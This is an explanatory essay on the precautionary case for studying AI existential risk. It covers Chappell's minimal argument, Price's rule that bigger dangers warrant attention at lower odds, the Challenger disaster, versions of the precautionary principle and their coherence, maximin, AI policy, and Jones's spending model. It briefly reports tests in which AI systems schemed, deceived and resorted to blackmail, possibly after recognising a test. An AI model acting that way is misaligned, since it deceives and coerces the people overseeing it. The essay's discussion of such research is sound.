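# The precautionary case for studying AI risk, and the record of failed claims of impossibility

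## What does the precautionary argument say?

The precautionary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a catastrophe from AI deserves serious study even if its probability is small or unknown. Proponents reason that the loss would be vast and that experts who confidently dismissed earlier dangers and inventions have sometimes been badly wrong. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control of its own future. The worst such events are called "existential". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes on its blog, covers early extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future.

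The worry reached a wide public in 2023. Goudarzi (2023) reported that on May 30 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signers included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods those companies use. AI systems have become far more capable since. They write code, design drugs and make photorealistic video, as the science writer Tom Chivers notes in UnHerd, and by the end of 2026 the strongest of them often finish, unaided, a software job that would take a skilled person a day or more. These advances are not a catastrophe, but they make it hard to dismiss machines that outperform people as science fiction, and several companies are openly trying to build such machines.

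### Probability, loss and a house fire

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Home insurance illustrates both. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle-free home insurance claim* (2024), about 88% of American homeowners have a policy and only around 5% of those file a claim in a given year, while claims for fire and lightning averaged $83,991 between 2018 and 2022. Suppose a household has a credence of 1 in 400 (a number chosen for easy arithmetic) that it will have such a fire this year. Its expected loss is $83,991 divided by 400, or about $210. Although the fire will probably never happen, the household may sensibly pay more than $210 for cover, because it can afford the premium but might not be able to afford the damage.

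Insurance is an imperfect model for AI, though. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Insurers also pay after the fire, and nobody could compensate humanity for extinction. Studying a risk is more like having an electrician check the wiring, because researchers investigate how a harm could come about, how likely it is and what would reduce it. NASA, the American space agency, has a standing policy of studying risks this way. Its engineers use probabilistic risk assessment mainly for events that are improbable, very damaging and too rare to have left much data.

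### Chappell's premises

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, set out in January what he called an "ultra-minimal" case for worrying. In paraphrase:

1. Humanity will sooner or later develop artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics or society will. No one can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
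2. The stakes are so high that no one can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could credibly lose power over its affairs by degrees.
4. Humanity should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. Such risks warrant urgent investigation and spending on precautions, and even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that people cannot be confident of surviving is a risk of this kind.

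Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures. He does not specify what form the response should take, because he is arguing against people who think the subject is not worth discussing at all.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, which is larger than the chance that it arrives and destroys us. Someone who thinks it has a 1% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it does, should put the chance of catastrophe by that route at one in a thousand. Chappell does not estimate the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he did estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century. Anything from 0.1% to 5% seemed reasonable to him, and he leaned toward 1%, though he admitted that the figures were basically made up. He spread his credence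 over several ways of estimating the risk. Humanity's long survival so far is reassuring, but the opinions of many AI experts are not. Anyone who cannot rule out the more pessimistic approaches has to give them some weight, which is enough to keep the total well above zero.

Some readers rejected the premises outright. One commenter on the essay, fergusq, put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1% and saw little evidence that this decade is special. Fergusq argued that current language models lack the essential ability to notice what they cannot do and efficiently learn it, and that fast early progress proves little, since a century passed between Charles Babbage's design for a general computer and the first working one. Chappell answered that a decade of startling progress, in which a fair number of experts expect more, is no ordinary decade, and that "there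 is a credible chance" is a much weaker claim than "it will happen". That seems a sufficient defense of his first premise. To put the chance well under 1%, a skeptic has to be more than 99% sure that present methods will not get close to superintelligence, and the last few years have undermined that kind of certainty.

The same commenter also objected that AI risk already gets plenty of money and attention, and that nobody can study a technology that does not exist. This objection is more awkward because, if it is right, the danger could be real and the research still useless. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to comment. There is at least something to study, however. Chivers mentions tests in which some AI systems schemed, deceived and resorted to blackmail, and says they may have done so because they recognized a test and played the expected part. Researchers can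 use existing systems to investigate which explanation is right. How far the answer would apply to a superintelligence is much less clear.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Chappell's fourth premise depends on a more general rule about risk. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, states it this way: the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A little algebra shows why. If dealing with a danger costs *c*, and the loss would be *L* with probability *p*, the expected loss *pL* drops below *c* only when *p* is smaller than *c/L*. Make the loss a thousand times bigger and the bar for ignoring it sits a thousand times lower. (Whether spending *c* would actually reduce the danger is a separate matter.)

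Aviation regulators have applied this principle for years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures of an airliner's systems by their effects and sets a maximum frequency for each grade. The figures below come from its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Grade of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
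|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

For the catastrophic grade, the regulator generally does not accept a calculation on its own as proof, because the analysis is itself uncertain.

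In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. This prompted Price and a colleague, Matthew Connolly, to reply in a letter, which the journal published that October. In a later paper, Price goes further and calls the dismissal "little short of reckless". He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out, least of all with the certainty that a danger of this size demands. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future harms, since good regulation has to deal with both.

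The critics' argument is better than the editorial's tone suggests. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around distant ones impractical. Time and money are limited, and Price grants that someone has to choose how to divide them. But the argument about unknowns is an objection to planning. If nobody knows enough to plan, that is a reason to find out more, provided that doing so is possible and doesn't take much time or money.

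### The Challenger example

Price's main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours against flying. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials reacted with open disdain.

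The quarrel reflected two very different ideas of how dangerous the shuttle was. Price writes that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, treats the managers' figure as an estimate rather than a target. So does a later NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The difference matters because missing a target is a more ordinary failing than misjudging the actual risk by a factor of a thousand. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. There was already evidence against such a figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket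 flights, and hot gas had eroded O-rings on previous shuttle missions. Officials took the safe return of those missions as a sign that the erosion was tolerable.

Even the engineers underestimated the risk. According to a news report quoted on collectSPACE, a NASA study decades later put the odds of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, which included *Challenger*'s last flight.

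IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* recounts that during the Apollo program, NASA commissioned a full numerical study that put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home below 5%. Apollo crews went on to do it six times. The estimate was evidently far too pessimistic, which shows that early risk figures can err toward alarm as well as complacency. But NASA responded to the study by avoiding such analysis, partly so as not to worry the public, and then designed the shuttle without a sound idea of the risk.

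The *Challenger* disaster is good evidence for listening to specialists who can say what will break, but weaker evidence for worrying about a machine that no one has built. Price concedes that the Thiokol engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, and that nobody has a comparable relationship to a superintelligence. The engineers could also point to damaged seals and a forecast of freezing weather.

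### Who has to prove what

Price also concludes from his principle that the burden of proof in the AI debate is unequal. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the side whose error would be worse has to prove more. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an AI catastrophe would be the worst error of all, so those who want to dismiss it, even experts, must meet a much higher standard than those who want it investigated.

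This argument is persuasive if the proposal is only to study the risk, since a false alarm then wastes some researchers' time. If the proposal is to stop developing AI, a false alarm means losing whatever the technology would have brought, perhaps including new medicines, and is no longer so much less harmful than a missed danger. Price does not always separate the case for research from the case for stopping. He takes the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, then immediately says that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But a risk can be worth investigating long before anyone has shown that it is too high to accept. He also deals only briefly with the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone described a large enough disaster,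 a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### Two supports and three conclusions

The size of the stakes is a reason to take even a small credence in AI risk seriously, but not a reason to hold it. The poor record of confident dismissal is meant to supply that reason. Chivers relies on this record when he compares today's skeptics with Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who in 1933 dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". He argues that a layperson at the time should have been uncertain because eminent physicists disagreed, and that the same is true of anyone now who sees Hinton warn of extinction while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls the idea preposterous. Either part of the argument can fail without the other. If the historical cases turn out to be a biased sample, the stakes are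 still as large, and Chappell's method of spreading credence over several approaches still yields a number above zero.

The argument can also support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that people should study the risk, as a homeowner has the wiring checked. This requires only that the research have a fair chance of finding something useful at a modest cost. A stronger conclusion is that they should take cheap precautions, like fitting a smoke alarm, which requires naming a measure and showing that it would help. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed one candidate, a legal duty on big AI companies to disclose how they test their most advanced models for safety. The strongest conclusion is that governments or companies should restrict the technology itself, which requires showing that the safety gained would outweigh the benefits lost and that the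 restriction would hold. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called on AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to raise the alarm about AI, wants an indefinite moratorium.

Chappell's premises, if sound, support study and some precautions, and his earlier essay explicitly rejects devoting nearly all of the world's resources to the problem. The May 2023 statement describes reducing the risk as a priority but specifies no measures, so a person could sign it and still refuse to sign the call for a pause. Chivers thinks the most likely outcome is that people survive and mostly benefit from AI. He says he can follow Yudkowsky's logic, but his position is closer to Amodei's.

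## What does the precautionary principle require, and is it coherent?

The precautionary principle in environmental law is older than Price's rule that bigger dangers deserve attention even when they are less likely, but the two are related. The principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to leave a serious threat unaddressed. These rules differ so much that one might support a research budget and another a ban. Critics also argue that the stricter versions are incoherent because they forbid the precautions they require.

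### From German law to Brussels

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* roughly means foresight, although Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, writing in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), understands it more broadly as a kind of good housekeeping in which citizens, business and the state manage change together. German legislators built the idea into their clean-air laws in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), a collection of official texts, includes German wording from 1976 that required environmental policy to protect natural resources and use them carefully, as well as to ward off imminent hazards and repair damage.

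When governments turned to pollution in the North Sea, the main issue became how much scientific proof they needed before acting. In 1984 they agreed that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects". Three years later, ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had clearly established a causal link to harm. By 1990 they were promising to act against persistent, toxic pollutants even with no scientific evidence to prove such a link.

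The best-known version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is milder. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still cite other reasons. As Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), someone who takes no precautions at all complies with this wording, so long as they don't use uncertainty as the excuse.

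The Wingspread statement, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at a conference in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the damage would not be serious or irreversible, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that proponents must prove safety to some agreed threshold, and calls some critics' belief that they must prove it with absolute certainty a misconception. The article adds that this burden has the useful side effect of giving companies a reason to investigate whether their products are safe, whereas they would have a reason not to investigate if they could carry on until somebody proved harm.

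By then the principle was the subject of a trade dispute. The European Union had used it to justify restrictions on American hormone-treated beef and genetically modified food, and the United States called it ill-defined and a barrier to trade. The European Commission responded with a communication in February 2000. Jordan and O'Riordan list the communication's main demands in *The precautionary principle*, a legal and policy history. Officials must examine the available science and identify the gaps before they invoke the principle. Their measures must be proportionate and consistent, take account of costs and benefits, and should not aim for zero risk. They may listen to a credible minority of scientists. Precautions stay in place only while the data remain inadequate and the risk looks too high, so research comes before a restriction and continues after it. Greenpeace objected that treating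 precautions as a short-term response undermined the whole principle.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found a common structure in the different versions of the principle. According to Turner and Hartzell, who build on his 2002 paper, every version contains a damage condition (how bad the feared effect must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must link the activity to the effect) and a remedy. Changing any of the three produces a new precautionary principle. The table applies Manson's scheme to several versions, including one called the phase-out rule here. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) quotes that rule from recent philosophy. The last row restates the weakest conclusion of the argument about AI in the same form.

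| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Unspecified precautions |
| Phase-out rule | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |
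| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Whatever precaution is under discussion |
| Study of AI risk | Catastrophe | A credible possibility | Research |

A version of the precautionary principle is stronger if it applies to milder harms, requires less evidence, or prescribes a more drastic remedy. Manson thought the catastrophe principle hopeless and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering. But God might instead punish those who believe out of fear, and any precaution might likewise lead to a catastrophe of its own. Requiring a great deal of scientific evidence before calling something a threat also causes a problem. Turner and Hartzell note that the principle would then no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

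Research can be one of the remedies. Manson's list runs from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity, but looking for alternatives is different from studying how dangerous the activity is. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's collection includes an example that covers both. In 1991 the parties to the London Dumping Convention, a treaty on waste at sea, agreed to a precautionary approach that included scientific research, efforts to reduce uncertainty, and monitoring to catch harm early.

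The economist Alan Randall goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a good remedy both protects people and produces evidence about the threat. The more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the刻smaller the threat and the weaker the existing evidence needed to justify it. On that view, research needs less justification than anything else in the table. Research is also often necessary, because nobody can pick the most effective precaution without some idea of what causes the harm. But it protects people only if somebody acts on the results.

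### The dilemma

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, grants in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions, and he puts Rio among them. Strong versions run into trouble because precautions can also do harm. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the name "dilemma objection" for the argument that weak versions are true but trivial, while strong ones forbid both action and inaction. For example, giving antibiotics before surgery prevents infections but also helps resistant bacteria evolve, so a rule against any plausible and serious hazard would both require and forbid prescribing them. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they fixate on one threat at a time.

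A strong version of the precautionary principle also contradicts itself when applied to AI. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids building advanced systems, which might escape human control, and it forbids banning them, since a ban might prevent new medicines that would have saved lives. Some technology enthusiasts have turned this objection into a rival rule, the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004. It starts from the freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants a restriction to count the opportunities it would destroy. That is a fair requirement for a ban, but it does little to weaken the case for studying AI risk.

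Steel shows that requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction. Whenever the side effects of a precaution also meet the minimum, the principle again recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. He also rejects the suggestion that each precaution be judged only against the danger that prompted it. Doctors, for example, have good reason to consider resistance, a side effect of antibiotics, when they decide how to prescribe them.

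### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His complaint differs from Sunstein's. He did not try to show that the principle gives contradictory advice. He proved that it conflicts with other requirements that a sensible rule for making decisions ought to meet. Boyer-Kassem sets out the more powerful of his two theorems, which says that nobody can accept all of these conditions at once:

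1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would make up for this exactly.
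3. Dominance: never prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well in every possible situation.
4. Total order: the decision-maker can compare any two acts, and the preferences never run in a circle.

"Fatal" here simply marks any outcome bad enough to trigger the principle.

A numerical example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows why the trade-off condition and the precaution condition cannot both be right. One gamble has four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10. A second gamble has the same possible results, but the chances of +10 and −10 are 15% each, and the chances of +5 and −5 are 35% each. Both gambles average zero, so the smaller chance of the worst result exactly offsets the smaller chance of the best. If only −10 counts as fatal, the two gambles are equally good under the trade-off condition, but the second is better under the precaution condition because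 its chance of a fatal result is 15% rather than 25%.

Boyer-Kassem's best reply is that defenders of the principle never accepted the trade-off condition. They think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can outweigh them, which contradicts the condition. He also objects that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can make such a list, as with the chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer.

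His remaining objection is that the precaution condition, as worded, compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. He gives no figures, but suppose plan Y could kill the team in one way, with a probability of 20%, and plan X could kill them in eight different ways, each with a probability of about 5%. Plan X is twice as dangerous overall, but the condition selects it, a result no advocate of precaution would want, because it compares only 20% with 5%.

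Peterson defended his result in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objection in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The argument has since moved in Peterson's favor. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proved a more general theorem that needs neither dominance nor total order and allows for probabilities and values that nobody can compare. Instead of the old trade-off condition, it assumes only that the noticeably riskier option is acceptable in at least one pair of options, and the contradiction still follows. Anyone who wants precaution as a rule for choosing therefore has to say that no benefit could justify a noticeably greater chance of catastrophe. Some people may be willing to say this about human extinction, but it is hard to accept.

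Stewart suggests that decision-makers first weigh costs and benefits, keeping every option that comes out best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. They would then use caution to choose among those options. For AI, caution would play a bigger role the less people knew about the probabilities.

None of this undermines the Rio version, which rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay but leaves the choice of measures open. Peterson himself allowed that the principle might guide beliefs instead of actions. The philosopher Hans Jonas had similarly urged people to give prophecies of doom more heed than prophecies of bliss, without saying how much more. This would be a poor rule for research. Critics cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warn that discounting reassuring evidence distorts beliefs in the long run, and scientists who did so could not find out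 how large the risk from AI is.

### Gardiner and the worst case

Another way to rescue the principle is to limit it to cases where it plainly works. Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities: look at the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it is absurdly timid. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 to use it only under certain conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

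1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic, a condition like the one that, as Hopster notes, Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement".

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, and Gardiner thinks that they capture what people are arguing about when they argue about climate change.

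In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) makes this kind of case for regulating AI. He argues that the technology's path is uncertain and that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, so maximin favors regulation over waiting for better numbers. He called SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill thirteen days after the article was published.

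Tokson is right that regulators often have to act without firm numbers, but his case doesn't fit Gardiner's conditions very well. He also argues that experts can estimate the danger by multiplying the probabilities of its parts (that someone builds a supercapable AI, that it has the wrong goals, and so on). The better those estimates are, the less need there is for a rule that ignores probabilities. The condition about gains is even harder to meet, since a patient waiting for a cure cares a great deal about what AI might bring. And basic safety requirements would at best make a catastrophe less likely, not impossible. The worst outcome would be the same with or without them, so maximin gives no reason to prefer them. Tokson's real reason for regulating seems to be that it lowers the probability of disaster, which is a good reason but not a maximin one.

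The rule has an even stranger result for research. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail. Hansson assigns a value of −5 to the harm the chemical would do to animals that drink the water, and −12 to the death of the lake.

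| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake would recover anyway | Lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Research on AI risk is in the same position as the iron acetate. At worst, the catastrophe happens anyway and the money is gone too, so strict maximin advises against spending it. (If extinction is so bad that the money makes no difference, the two options tie.) Gardiner avoids this conclusion because his conditions require a guaranteed acceptable minimum, which research doesn't provide, but for the same reason his principle doesn't support research either.

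Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, handles the case better. Regret is the gap between what people got and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Doing nothing about the lake could lead to a regret of 7 (−12 instead of −5), while treating it could lead to a regret of at most 5, so the rule favors treatment. With AI, the largest regret from funding research on AI risk is the money spent, while the largest regret from refusing to fund it is a catastrophe that the research would have prevented. Someone still has to judge whether the research could prevent one.

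Sunstein, whose books include *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst Case Scenarios* (2007), also has a principle for catastrophes. He wants governments to weigh improbable disasters by their full expected loss, because people tend to neglect them. He would let governments pay extra for safety, as a buyer of insurance does, and consider maximin where nobody can assign probabilities. They would have to count the downsides of each precaution, including any disaster it might cause. The principle therefore addresses the downsides of delaying AI directly. But it relies mostly on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it gives little guidance to someone who distrusts every estimate of the danger.

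Steel similarly objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out decisions that are already easy, in which many other rules would give the same answer. They offer no help, he argues, when a precaution is expensive or might not work, and both can be true of precautions against AI.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's own proposal starts from the premise that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Governments should therefore avoid decision methods that can leave them unable to act when the science is uncertain. Within that limit, they can decide case by case which harms and how much evidence call for which remedy, as in Manson's scheme. Their choices also have to be proportionate, which for Steel means two things. A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it (consistency), and cheaper precautions are preferable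 among those that pass this test (efficiency).

If the precautionary principle aims to prevent catastrophe and requires only that one be possible, it cannot justify a ban on advanced AI. It recommends the ban because AI might cause a catastrophe, but it also recommends against the ban because an AI system might have helped to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill most of humanity. If the principle instead requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, the result depends on the facts. There may be a plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and there may or may not be one for the ban, for instance if only careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones built the technology instead.

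Slower progress in medicine would not count against the ban at this stage, because it is a drawback but not a catastrophe. Such drawbacks count only under efficiency, as a reason to choose a precaution with smaller ones. That seems to give them too little weight if the delay lasted decades. A government that took Steel's advice would still need another way to decide whether the safety was worth the drawbacks.

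Research passes the consistency test far more easily. It is hard to see how measuring a system's tendency to deceive people could kill a large share of humanity, though an experiment that involved building a dangerous system might. Research also costs less than a ban, so it is the more efficient choice wherever it would be enough. Steel also warns against comparing costs in a way that makes uncertainty a reason for continual delay, and calling for more study each time a decision is due would violate his principle.

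### Precaution in AI law and policy

Some lawyers think that governments already have a duty to regulate AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that it applies to a possible threat of extinction even though scientists disagree about the probability. They derive the duty by combining this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which can require states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. In their view, existing laws did not fulfil this duty. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and requires a way to switch some others off safely, but does not directly confront the danger of extinction.

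Their first step is the more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's legal content. The European Commission called it a full and general principle of international law in 2000, but attached those conditions about proportion and cost. Jordan and O'Riordan describe how the European Court of Justice extended the principle from the environment to human health in 1998, in a case about British beef. Extending it to AI would be a bigger step. Even if a court did so, states could disagree about whether the duty required disclosure rules, safety tests or a ban.

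The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban, because what it recommends depends on how many decisions a government considers together. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and brings real benefits, so a government that judges systems one by one may never find enough danger to trigger precaution. A government that judges them all together may easily find enough. In a hypothetical case, a hundred systems that each carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would carry a combined chance of about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify which way of counting is correct, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

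Her criticism applies to any rule with a threshold. A rule based on expected loss is much less vulnerable, because it counts even small added risks, however a government groups its decisions. The criticism also matters less for research, since one study of how AI systems deceive people can inform decisions about many systems.

Other writers reject the precautionary approach to AI outright. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the idea that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson, who wrote his article partly in answer to them, replies that this would invalidate a great many existing laws. He has a point, though theirs is at least a serious objection to bans. The exchange also suggests that the weak version of the principle is less trivial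 than Sunstein supposes, because the two sides disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to hold back.

Much of this dispute is now framed as a debate about "evidence-based" AI policy. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), agree that policy needs evidence but warn that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the evidence, and they list 15 goals for laws that would help researchers and officials find and study the risks. Such a law could require companies to disclose information without limiting what they build. It would impose some costs on companies, which funding research does not, but a government could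 adopt it without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

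## How much research can a small probability justify?

A government can require disclosure without settling on a probability of catastrophe, but it needs one to set a research budget, because the right amount to spend depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the research would achieve. Economists have tried to estimate that amount with a method governments already use for car safety and air pollution.

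The method starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect to save one life. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use about $10 million when they judge safety rules. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* applies the figure to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, about eight times what the airbags cost.

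The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). (He has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic.) If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). People would pay this once to protect the rest of their lives, so Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arrive and gets 5% to 10% of income a year.

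That amount is an upper limit, because it is the price of removing the risk completely. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much. The limit may also be too high, because agencies derive their figure from much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and people may be unable to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, and lost nearly 4% of GDP. He argues that they might reasonably give up a similar amount over a risk from AI that many experts consider at least as large. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody can be sure 4% was the right amount. It was also obvious how staying at home would help people avoid a virus, but nobody knows what an equal sacrifice would do about AI.

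### How well would the money work?

Jones therefore has to assume how much spending reduces the risk. The model has a single threat that arrives at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the baseline case. The risk is 1% if nobody does anything. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the other half. After spending *k* years' worth of GDP, the risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*k*.

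Jones calculates that, on these assumptions and with no weight on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

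However, these percentages don't fit the reasoning behind them. Jones estimates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP, more than twice that benefit, and would remove only two-thirds of that risk. The equation seems to compare the benefit with one year's spending rather than all ten.

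Correcting this reduces the best amount to spend in the baseline case to nothing. By Jones's rough test, some spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of eliminating all of that risk (0.6). The product is 3 in the baseline case, but 0.3 without the misplaced factor of ten. The simulations use the same equation, so their results are also too high.

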